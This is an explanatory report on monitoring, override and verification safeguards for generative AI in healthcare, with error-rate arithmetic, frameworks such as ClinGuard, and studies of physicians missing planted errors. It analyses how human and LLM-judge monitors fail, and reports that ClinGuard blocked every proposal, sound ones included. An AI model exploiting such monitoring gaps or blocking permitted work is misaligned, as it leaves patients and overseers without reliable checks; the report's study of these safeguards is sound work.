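# Evidence for monitoring, override and verification safeguards on deployed generative AI

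## What are these safeguards, and how is the spread of an AI error measured?

Generative AI is software that produces content such as text, images or audio, whereas predictive AI estimates how likely an event is. The most common kind of generative AI in workplaces is the large language model (LLM), which learns from text and produces text. An LLM's output can be fluent but wrong, and tests before launch do not establish how often this will happen afterwards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and controlled tests leave out much of the variety of real use. Organisations therefore keep safeguards running after launch. These are routines meant to stop an AI error from causing harm. Organisations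 monitor the system, let people override it, and have someone verify its outputs before anyone acts on them.

A doctor's reply to a patient illustrates all three. Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can write to their care team (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). Clinicians at the hospital group BJC and its partner university, WashU, receive more than 5 million messages a year. Their drafting tool reads the incoming message and relevant parts of the medical record, then suggests a reply. The clinician can start from that draft or from a blank page. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, describes a similar tool that drafts notes explaining test results, which clinicians then review and edit.

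Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, but the model drafts a reply that says yes and doesn't account for the warfarin. Tests have found errors this serious. In Chen and colleagues (2024), one of the studies that Hu and colleagues review, oncologists assessed AI drafts for 100 hypothetical patient messages and found that about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

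If the doctor sends the mistaken yes, the error reaches the patient. It may also enter her record, where the tool can pick it up when it drafts the next reply. This spread of an AI error into a later record, decision, action or AI output is called error propagation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, distinguishes two patterns that fit the patient's case. In "contamination", a system keeps a wrong state and reuses it, as when the mistaken yes shapes the next draft. In a "cascade", one error influences several later events. For example, a nurse might repeat the advice by phone, and a pharmacist might see it in the notes and not object.

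### Monitoring, override and verification

Verification means checking a single output against a source or an independent judgement before anyone acts on it. In the warfarin case, the doctor compares the draft with the medication list before sending the reply, to catch any false or missing statement in it. A colleague or a second program could also do this check. In consumer products, the user is usually responsible for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the companies behind commercial chatbots warn that the system can make mistakes and recommend that users check important information themselves.

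Override means rejecting or altering an output, or having the power to stop the system altogether. For example, the doctor changes the yes to a no, or a manager switches the drafting tool off for a week. Someone has to notice a problem before using an override, so it doesn't find errors. It gives the person who notices an error the means and authority to stop it from going ahead. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer also needs expertise and willingness to intervene.

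Monitoring means measuring a deployed system's outputs, use or effects over time to notice problems. A hospital's quality team might read a hundred sent replies each month and find that, since the last software update, drafts have begun to fail to account for medicines that other hospitals prescribed. No single doctor would see that pattern in her own inbox. The team can then change or restrict the tool, which protects patients who write later but helps those who already have their reply only if somebody calls them.

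Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more loosely, for any type of measurement after a system is at least partly in operation. Their six categories range from "functionality" (does the system still work as intended?) through security and legal compliance to large-scale effects on society. A hospital can therefore truthfully report that it monitors its drafting tool while measuring only whether the server is up. Measuring whether the replies are right is much harder because, as the National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) explains, analysts can score a predictive model's numbers for accuracy, but the quality of generated text is subjective and depends on context. Somebody has to read the reply and independently judge what a correct one would have contained. That judgement is the reference standard, which is needed to calculate any error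 rate.

All three safeguards appear in European law. The AI Act's article on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires that the people in charge can monitor the system's operation, can "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and can halt it with a stop button or something similar. The article also requires verification for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. These duties are not yet in force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 as the new starting date for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for the other.

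### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight often describe a human as "in" or "on" the loop, but use the terms inconsistently. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without her, and on the loop if the system goes ahead by default but she can prevent or change what it does. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

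A doctor who must press send is in the loop even if she does so two hundred times a day without reading a word, because on this test any compulsory sign-off is a gate, however routine. "Human in the loop" therefore describes a person's position in a process and doesn't indicate whether she checks anything.

If the software answers patients directly and a nurse reads the transcripts the next morning, the nurse is "on the loop". Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use the term only for this kind of after-the-fact supervision, sometimes with a rule that passes uncertain cases to a human. Baum and Laux also include someone who watches a live screen and can step in immediately. What matters for the patient is whether a correction can arrive before the output takes effect, and the length of the delay is a poor guide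 to that. The nurse can still stop the ibuprofen advice if the hospital holds the replies overnight and releases them only after she has reviewed them, but if they went out at once, she can only try to limit the damage and prevent a repeat.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and says it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high. On-the-loop supervision takes less human effort, but it relies on vigilance, which fades. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output with too little scrutiny, can weaken both.

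The loop vocabulary also doesn't distinguish people who form their own judgement before seeing the AI's output from those who don't. One doctor might read the patient's question and decide on her answer before looking at the draft, while another reads the draft first and asks herself whether it seems all right. Both occupy the same place in the process and press the same button. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate dimension and argue that a human's value as an independent check often depends on it. The difference also greatly affects the arithmetic.

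### Kinds of evidence, from paper to practice

Evidence about these safeguards comes in several kinds, which sit at different distances from a real patient.

The framework is farthest away. It is a document, based on expertise and argument, that sets out who should check what, and when. A good framework can reveal a gap in an organisation's plans before anything goes wrong. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to a hiring system, they found two official overseers, each of whom might leave the job to the other. But filling in a template does not measure an error rate, so a framework cannot show that fewer errors reach people.

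A simulation study uses invented, replayed or staged tasks whose results affect no real case. Researchers can know the right answers, which is a great advantage. They can deliberately place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in an output and count how many each reviewer finds. They can also give every reviewer the same drafts and randomly assign different checking methods, so they can tell what caused a difference. However, no patient is waiting, participants know they are being studied, and the researchers choose how common the errors are. Many studies of patient messages are simulations, including 16 of the 23 in the review by Hu and colleagues. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, published in May 2026, includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports a similar tendency to use simulated or de-identified messages.

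In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate draft replies to 51 real messages without knowing which of three systems had produced each draft. On a five-point scale, drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95, while drafts from two systems managed by the institution averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The researchers did not measure editing time or patient outcomes, and they state that they did not establish clinical safety. Similar caution applies when AI is the checker. LLMs can find errors that researchers have inserted into radiology reports, but *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* treats this as a benchmark result, not as evidence of fewer errors in live reporting.

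Silent deployment runs the system in the workplace but hides its outputs from the people who make the decisions. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as forward-looking testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect care. For the drafting tool, this means running it on today's inbox, storing the drafts and having reviewers judge them. Small and colleagues (2024), also in the review by Hu's team, had 16 primary care physicians rate drafts that nobody had seen in use. This method can measure how often the tool is wrong on this hospital's own messages, but not how often doctors would catch the mistakes, because they don't see the drafts while working. For the same reason, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, it cannot directly establish savings in workload or reporting time. Practice also varies between hospitals; a July 2026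 review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found that silent trials still lack a standard method.

In a live single-site study, working clinicians receive the drafts and patients receive the replies, so researchers can observe how clinicians check drafts under real time pressure. All seven live studies that Hu and colleagues found were pilots of OpenAI's GPT-4 inside Epic's record system, and they mostly tracked draft use, time, workload and clinicians' opinions. In the only one that randomised access to the drafts, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians the tool early and others late, and found that the drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. Without such a comparison group, a change after launch could just as easily come from a new mix of patients or a change in staffing, so Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomisation where feasible. Even a randomised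 result from one hospital may depend on that hospital's working habits.

A multi-site evaluation studies live use in several separate workplaces under one protocol. It can show whether a safeguard works in places that did not design it, and how much its performance varies between them. But adding sites does not supply a comparison group. If ten hospitals all switch the tool on together, each can be compared only with its own earlier results. A cluster-randomised trial has both several sites and a comparison group, because it randomly assigns whole groups, such as clinics, to work with or without the safeguard.

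This ordering reflects how close the evidence is to practice, not how strong it is. Without a reference standard, a live study of thousands of patients can fail to identify a single missed error, while a small simulation with seeded errors can measure the exact catch rate for the people and errors it included.

### The arithmetic of an escaped error

Let *e* be the error rate, the share of AI outputs that contain an error. Let *d* be the catch rate, the share of those errors that a check finds and repairs. Repair belongs in the definition, since a doctor who senses that something is off and fixes the wrong sentence has not helped. The share of all outputs that go out with an AI error is then

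*e* × (1 − *d*).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 50 contain an error, so *e* is 5%. One check catches 60% of the errors, which removes 30 and leaves 20, or 2% of all drafts. The escape rate, the share of erroneous outputs that pass every check and go into use, is 20 out of 50, or 40%. A hospital that wants to sound safe will quote the 2%, but that figure is low partly because the model got 950 drafts right before any check.

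Now add another check that also catches 60% of errors when tested alone. The tempting calculation multiplies: 40% of 40% of 50 errors is 8. That is right only if the checks are independent, so that an error which slipped past the first is no harder than average for the second. The general formula is

*e* × (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂),

where *d*₂ is the second check's catch rate *on the errors that the first one missed*. Suppose that rate is only 20%. The second check then finds 4 of the remaining 20, and 16 errors reach patients, twice as many as the independent calculation promised.

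Testing the second check by itself would not reveal this, because it still catches 30 of the original 50 errors, exactly 60%. But the first check had already removed 26 of those. With two checks that each catch 60% alone, the number of errors that escape both can be anywhere from 0, if their blind spots never overlap, to 20, if they overlap completely. Overlap is likely when both checkers rely on the same information. If the patient's warfarin came from another hospital and is missing from the medication list, the doctor who consults the list will miss it, and so will the pharmacist who consults it after her. Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants have long had a scale for this dependence between two people's actions, running from zero to complete, although the original numbers behind it had no empirical basis. The AI Act's requirement of two *separate* confirmations of a biometric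 match is aimed at the same problem.

Checkers also introduce errors. A false correction is a change that makes a correct output wrong: the doctor misreads the chart and alters a dose that the model had right. If *f* is the share of correct drafts that reviewers spoil, the total rate of wrong replies becomes

*e* × (1 − *D*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*,

where *D* is the catch rate of all the checks together. In the example, reviewers who spoil 2% of the 950 correct drafts add 19 errors. The table keeps that figure at 19 however many checks there are, for simplicity; in practice another reviewer might add more or undo some.

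| Arrangement | AI errors that escape | Escape rate | Wrong replies sent, with false corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| One check | 20 | 40% | 39 |
| Two checks, independent | 8 | 16% | 27 |
| Two checks, second catches 20% of what the first missed | 16 | 32% | 35 |

In the last row, reviewers introduce more than half of the wrong replies. Their share grows as models improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts contained an error, the single check would remove 6 of those errors but spoil about 20 good drafts, so patients would receive about 24 wrong replies instead of the 10 they would receive with no check. Checking reduces the number of wrong replies only when *e* × *D* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

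A raw count treats all errors as equal, but some are more harmful than others. Stopping the ibuprofen advice may matter as much as stopping a fair number of wrong clinic opening hours. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by the reduced likelihood and severity of harm, so a study that applies their definition has to grade errors by severity as well as count them.

### Why an override rate does not show whether a safeguard works

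Most software automatically records whether a user accepted, edited or discarded a suggestion. This makes the override rate, the share of outputs that people reject or alter, the easiest measure to collect. Organisations are likely to use it first, but it cannot replace the catch rate.

In the 1,000-draft example with one check, the reviewers change 49 drafts, repairing 30 errors and spoiling 19 correct drafts, so their override rate is 4.9%. At a hypothetical second clinic with the same tool, reviewers repair 11 errors and spoil 38 correct drafts, which gives the same override rate. But the first clinic sends out 39 wrong replies and the second sends out 77, which is more than if its doctors had approved every draft unread.

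Real override rates are harder still to interpret, because people also change drafts for reasons unrelated to error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a May 2026 analysis of AI-drafted visit notes, found that clinicians corrected names and doses, but also turned paragraphs into lists, moved text between sections and cut repetition. Some drafts are also rejected without being judged, for example when a doctor habitually types her own replies. Average use of the drafts was no higher than 20% in the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, but this doesn't show that clinicians found the other 80% inadequate.

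The override rate depends on what counts as an override. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 2025 study from the Netherlands, followed 919 messages from 100 clinicians. The clinicians chose a blank reply over the AI draft in 42% of cases. Among the replies that started from the draft, only 43% kept more than a tenth of its wording. If the heavily rewritten replies also count as overrides, the rate rises from 42% to 75%. The one exchange that the study prints in full includes changes to both medical substance and tone. The draft advised a patient with norovirus to wait until three weeks after the symptoms before sending a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks after the virus, and added sympathy and a get-well wish. A log of edited characters would not distinguish the medical change from the change in tone.

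A low rate is as ambiguous as a high one. Poursoltan and colleagues note that minimal editing may mean the model was accurate or the reviewer barely looked. An evaluator also cannot assume that the human was right when human and machine disagree. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which generative AI extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human staff, the staff had made an error and the AI had the correct answer.

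To calculate a catch rate from overrides, someone has to judge a sample of drafts against a reference standard, including drafts that nobody changed. In the example, reviewing only the overridden drafts would separate the 30 good repairs from the 19 bad ones, but it would miss the 20 errors that the doctors approved. Without those, nobody can calculate what share of all errors the doctors caught.

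## What do the published frameworks propose, and how much of it has been tested?

Reading enough outputs to calculate a catch rate takes expert time, and one health system may use language models for hundreds of jobs. Most published frameworks are attempts to organise this work by specifying what to measure, who must approve what, and when to switch a system off.

### Monitoring abilities instead of tasks

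*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring, in which hospitals monitor the abilities that many jobs share, such as summarising, instead of monitoring each job separately.

Kellogg and colleagues contrast general-purpose LLMs with older, predictive models. Developers might train a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on records from a particular group of patients. As patients and treatments change, they match those records less well and the model becomes less accurate, so it makes sense to monitor each model for that decline. A general-purpose LLM has no such starting point, because its developers did not train it for one clinical task or population. Kellogg and colleagues expect its performance to vary for other reasons, such as reworded prompts, outdated medical knowledge and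 different ways of using the tool. They also expect a weakness in one ability to affect every task that relies on that ability.

A hospital that adopts the proposal first registers its uses of each model under eight families of ability: summarising, extracting information, classifying, supporting decisions, simplifying text, translating, retrieving documents, and guarding against unsafe outputs. For each family it picks measures from nine dimensions, including factual accuracy, reasoning, stability when the input changes, and how often users accept or edit the output. It then screens large volumes of output cheaply, using automated scores and a "judge", a separate LLM that grades outputs, and people review the flagged cases. When errors increase, a designated person looks for the cause. The remedy might be a new prompt, a better interface or more training for users, and the team also tests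 related models for the same fault.

Kellogg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an imagined hospital that uses LLMs to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally notice missing information in each type of document, but too rarely to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the three sets of reports, it finds that omissions occur once the input passes a certain length. It then shortens the inputs for all three tasks.

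Pooling results across jobs can make a rise in errors much easier to detect. Suppose reviewers read 400 outputs from each of three jobs every month and normally find errors in 1% of them, or 4 per job. One month they find 8 in each job. Chance alone would produce 8 or more errors in a given job about one month in 20, so one job's result wouldn't be enough to be confident that the error rate had changed. Across all three jobs, the expected total is 12, and chance would produce 24 or more only about one month in 700.

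However, pooling can hide a fault that affects only one job. If the discharge instructions contained 12 errors while the other two jobs stayed at 4 each, the total would be 20. Chance would produce a total that high about one month in 47, but it would produce 12 or more errors in the discharge instructions only about one month in 1,100. A hospital would therefore want to check the separate figures too. Kellogg and colleagues reserve individual monitoring for very high-risk uses, which they expect to be a minority.

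If people in the two-tier review see only the outputs that the judge flags, the review can't catch more errors than the judge does. When the judge flags 60% of errors and the reviewer recognises 60% of those, the review catches only 36%. A flag might make the reviewer more attentive, but that could raise the total to at most 60%. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if both covered every output.

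That may be good enough for spotting trends, provided the judge keeps catching the same share of errors. If a software update makes the judge stricter, the hospital will see more flagged errors even though the outputs are no worse. Kellogg and colleagues recognise that judges need validation and periodic calibration by humans. That calibration has to include outputs the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones would not show what it missed.

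Kellogg and colleagues present no data from a hospital that has tried the method. They also do not specify how often to evaluate each ability or how large a rise in errors should trigger action, both of which a hospital would have to decide before running the system.

### Logging, sign-off and rollback

Other frameworks start from medical device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long promoted a "total product life cycle" approach, in which oversight continues from a device's design through its use. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (Armoundas and Singh, 2026) adapts this approach to software that changes often and can give different answers to the same question.

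Before launch, the manufacturer declares the system's operating limits, including how much its outputs vary, defines the points at which a human can override it, and lists the kinds of recommendation that nobody should act on. Once in use, the system logs each prompt, the information supplied with it, the settings that control randomness, and the model version. A human must approve high-impact actions. Updates follow a plan written in advance, which specifies what triggers a change, which fixed tests the new version must pass, how much worse it may perform on them, and when to restore the earlier version.

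Sign-off would give the warfarin patient's doctor a chance to stop the mistaken reply. An investigator could use the log afterwards to check whether the model received her medication list. If it didn't, the hospital needs to repair the data feed, because telling doctors to read more carefully would not fix the cause. If the mistakes began with an update, rolling it back would protect later patients.

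*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds an order for introducing such a system: test the components, run the system silently, evaluate it prospectively while clinicians keep control, and then monitor it in routine use. Each transition requires acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, and a way to reverse it. Success in silent deployment isn't enough to justify going live.

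Some of these controls depend on conditions a hospital may not be able to meet. Rollback requires control over the model version, but Kellogg and colleagues point out that hospitals have limited control over vendors' models and may not know when a vendor has changed one. Switching a system off requires staff who can still do the work without it. Kellogg and colleagues therefore recommend that professionals regularly practise high-impact tasks without AI.

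Many generative tools may also fall outside device regulation. Armoundas and Singh explain that software which recommends a diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient is typically a medical device, while software that summarises information for a human who can independently verify it typically isn't. The lighter treatment thus depends on whether the human can verify the information, regardless of how often people do so successfully. Armoundas and Singh list evidence standards for human-oversight workflows as one of six unmet priorities. The FDA has published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments by 19 October 2026, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

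### ClinGuard

Unlike most framework authors, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) built their framework, *ClinGuard*, as software. It sits between an LLM assistant and a hospital's other systems, and its four functions are to monitor, validate, govern and escalate. The paper's main example is the transfer of a patient from hospital to a nursing facility. The assistant assembles a referral packet and proposes to send it, but cannot send anything itself.

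ClinGuard first checks that the assistant has permission to use the data and that every claim in the packet points to a source. It then compares the proposal with hospital and insurer rules, looks for missing or inconsistent information, and establishes who is responsible and whether someone must sign. It can approve the proposal, return it for revision, block it or refer it to a person. The final checks use fixed rules, so the same proposal and data produce the same verdict. A hospital might replace a vague term such as "unstable" with a measurable one, such as average arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. ClinGuard records every verdict in a log designed to expose tampering. If near misses or delays build up, it reduces what the assistant may do without human approval.

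Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard's checks by deliberately adding errors to 200 proposals based on synthetic patients and 100 based on an existing set of hospital records. They made five faulty versions of each proposal, with a missing prerequisite, an invented policy number, a skipped checkpoint, out-of-date patient information, or an unfinished task marked as complete. They counted a fault as caught only if the expected check flagged the faulty version but not the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% of the 500 in the hospital set. The checks took about a tenth of a second of a process that lasted around 25 seconds.

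The researchers derived these faults from the rules ClinGuard enforces, so the test mainly shows that the software works as designed. They say the results do not measure ClinGuard's sensitivity to naturally occurring errors.

ClinGuard also approved none of the proposals, not even the originals without planted faults. The test records lacked items such as required forms, insurance details and contact information. The experiment therefore can't show how often ClinGuard would let a sound referral through. Needless blocks could keep patients in hospital longer. Wu and colleagues describe a similar gap in the evidence for an earlier system, Sentinel Agents, which intercepted all 162 staged attacks in a demonstration. Its developers did not test it on harmless messages, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

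Wu and colleagues do not claim that ClinGuard improves safety, effectiveness or workload in live care. They plan a stepped-wedge trial at Duke Health, in which hospital units start with usual care and switch to ClinGuard at randomly assigned times. Each unit will first run the system silently, and clinicians will label the faults that occur. This could provide the first estimate of how well the checks catch naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. The main outcomes are the time taken to place a patient and the amount of rework; intercepted errors and near misses are secondary. Because the trial compares usual care with the assistant and checks together, it would not isolate the effect of the checks.

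### What the reviews counted

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, the July 2026 review that found no standard method for silent trials, also shows how little empirical work exists on safeguards in general. The review searched four databases, up to 28 February 2026, for studies of clinical AI after the development stage. It screened 628 records, assessed 153 articles in full and included 18. Of the 135 articles rejected after full reading, 36 were not original empirical studies or had no original data, and 34 covered only model development or internal testing.

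The review sorts the 18 studies by their main contribution into five groups, or "strata". The counts below come from applying the review's definitions to its descriptions of the studies.

| Kind of study | Number | What it can support | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring after launch | 3 | That monitoring can detect problems in practice | That one monitoring system improves outcomes more than another |
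| Near-live evaluation with hidden outputs | 2 | How the system behaves on current local data | How clinicians and AI interact in routine care |
| Methods for monitoring and updating | 4 | Which signals may matter and why monitoring may fail | That the methods work in live care |
| Robustness and safety before deployment | 4 | Whether performance differs between settings | That routine use is safe |
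| Governance, readiness and human factors | 5 | Which working conditions help or hinder oversight | Any direct effect on the safety of outputs |

Schinkel and colleagues (2023) monitored a deployed model in real time but withheld its outputs from clinicians. The table lists this study as near-live, but it could arguably be classed as live, which would make four live studies and one near-live study.

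The live studies covered skin lesions, bleeding in the brain, and a range of radiology tools that one institution had developed itself. In the skin study, Thomas and colleagues (2023) had consultants give a second reading and tracked patients who returned, to look for errors that nobody had flagged at the time. This comes much closer to measuring an escape rate than counting overrides does. But the study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the monitoring improved patients' outcomes.

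The other groups of studies explain why monitoring is necessary and difficult. Kwong and colleagues (2022) found that a model's performance fell markedly in its first silent trial. Kim and colleagues (2025) described how a successful model can appear to fail. If it correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate and staff treat her in time, she does not deteriorate, and the prediction looks like a false alarm. Retraining the model on such cases could make it worse.

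Only two of the 18 studies tested generative models' outputs, and the review classes both as research on safety before deployment. In one, an LLM helped readers interpret brain MRI reports faster and more accurately on average, but also led to some wrong changes. In the other, a model sometimes reasoned correctly about a radiology case and then gave the wrong conclusion, so a doctor who checked only the reasoning could approve a mistaken answer. A third study used ChatGPT to monitor another AI system, which detected bleeding in the brain. None of the live studies tested a safeguard on a generative model's outputs.

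The 18 studies came from the US, Canada, the UK, the Netherlands, Australia and China, and focused heavily on radiology. The review found no prospective interventional trials, so none of the studies assigned one group to a monitoring or oversight routine and compared it with another. The review contrasts this with the growing number of randomised trials of AI tools. Those trials can show whether a tool helps, but a tool can help on average even if its safeguards catch very few errors.

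These counts almost certainly understate how much evidence exists. The reviewers did not systematically search preprints, regulatory databases, vendors' documents or hospitals' own reports, where organisations often describe monitoring. They also included only English-language publications, did not register a protocol, and did not use a formal tool to assess the studies' risk of bias. Their findings therefore describe the peer-reviewed literature up to February 2026 and don't rule out that safeguards have been tested elsewhere.

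*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier from 25 published reviews. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after launch but contained little evidence about how it works in routine care. They also showed no settled standard for when a warning should trigger action or what the response should be. This only weakly supports the July count, because the two projects share several authors and searched the same databases up to the same date.

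*From Triage to Discharge* (2026) examines 46 papers on language-processing tools for emergency departments. Of these, 24 used past records and 21 used simulation or synthetic data. Only one collected data prospectively, alongside live care, and none reported a tool in use within an emergency department's workflow. Only 11 added human judgement to automated scores. These figures cover studies of tools rather than of safeguards, but if researchers rarely observe a tool in live use, they have few chances to observe its safeguards.

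Evidence about patient outcomes is scarce even for products on the market. According to TechTarget, a study of 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025 found registered prospective trials for 34 devices and an evaluation of patient-centred outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions, for three. Industry led 32 of the 34 trials.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil's short article does not identify the review, so this figure deserves less weight than the others. Its title also overstates the finding, because some projects may have had oversight that the studies did not mention.

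*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024. Most of the hospitals that did so lacked continuous detection of changes in data or performance. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a September 2026 study for Britain's National Health Service, retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two deployments. It found that data governance and procurement were more complete at launch than local testing, staff readiness, monitoring and rules for stopping the system. The researchers did not formally test whether different assessors would score the items alike, so the results suggest where gaps may lie but are not a validated measure of readiness.

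### What agreement among frameworks can show

Frameworks still have practical value. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for situations in which nobody is clearly responsible for monitoring or correcting a clinical AI system. It examines documented cases, including a sepsis model from Epic, and proposes duties for each stage of a system's life. According to El Arab and colleagues, an independent evaluation found that the sepsis model missed many cases, predicted risk poorly and could have burdened staff with alerts, although many hospitals were already using it. This is good evidence that hospitals should test a product locally before relying on it.

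Some measures need no trial to justify them. Without a log, investigators may be unable to reconstruct an error, and without someone authorised to stop a system, staff may keep using it while they work out whose decision it is. But the claim that a second reviewer, a compulsory sign-off or an LLM judge reduces the number of wrong outputs needs testing, because checkers can also introduce errors into correct outputs.

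The frameworks make largely similar recommendations. The reviews *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* both recommend local validation, monitoring of patient subgroups, controlled updates and the ability to roll back. The American Medical Association's October 2026 guidance on AI agents is more general and isn't binding. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it advises clinicians to ask what the AI does, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable.

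Such agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from independent tests of the proposals. El Arab and colleagues warn that themes may recur in the literature because papers share sources and repeatedly cite the same influential work. The agreement may therefore not be independent.

Frameworks can agree on a weak measure, as they do with the override rate. Kellogg and colleagues, Armoundas and Singh, Wu and colleagues, *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* and the two specialty reviews all recommend tracking overrides or edits in some form. Tracking these can reveal a change in how people use a system, but it can't replace measuring the catch rate. Kellogg and colleagues also propose that experts score a sample of outputs for factual errors, which would give a hospital the error rate of its drafts. To get the catch rate, the experts would also have to score the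 replies that doctors sent.

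## Do people catch AI errors in simulated tasks?

Simulations avoid most of that scoring because researchers know where they planted the errors. Participants edit drafts or make diagnoses using AI outputs, some of which contain a planted error, and the researchers count how many of those errors remain in the finished answers. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on human oversight is either conceptual or draws on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

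The count shows how many errors got through, but not why. A physician might approve a wrong draft because she trusted it and read it too quickly, which is automation bias. Or she might already share the AI's mistaken belief and would have made the same error without the draft. Separating these explanations requires a comparison group that never saw the faulty output, and few of the experiments had one.

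### Faulty replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested the same task as in the warfarin example by asking 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained significant errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third gave no warning about urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

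In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them. Only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis, and only one repaired all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% left each error in place, at least 20% of the physicians must have edited each faulty draft but still sent the error. In an override log, those edits would have looked like signs of careful review.

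The physicians' own impressions were also a poor warning of errors. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

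Biro and colleagues suggest that a "vigilance decrement" contributed to the misses, meaning that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most drafts were sound. Their experiment could not test this because every physician saw the same mix of drafts. It also did not have anyone write replies without AI, and a physician who had not kept up with the vaccination guidance might have given outdated advice unaided.

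The sample was also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 43% to 82%. Four errors are too few to show which kinds people find hardest to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues observe in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. If that holds more widely, human reviewers differ from LLM judges, which, in the paper's tests, detected added or altered content far more reliably than missing content. But there is little other evidence on human reviewers. In a preliminary study for *CARE* (2026), a tool that flags possible omissions in medical summaries, clinicians working without the flags highlighted about half of the content the tool would have flagged. Only three clinicians took part, and some of the flags may have been wrong.

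### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomised trial with a comparison group, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources.

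Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians then scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was 18.3 points when the researchers scored only each physician's top diagnosis.

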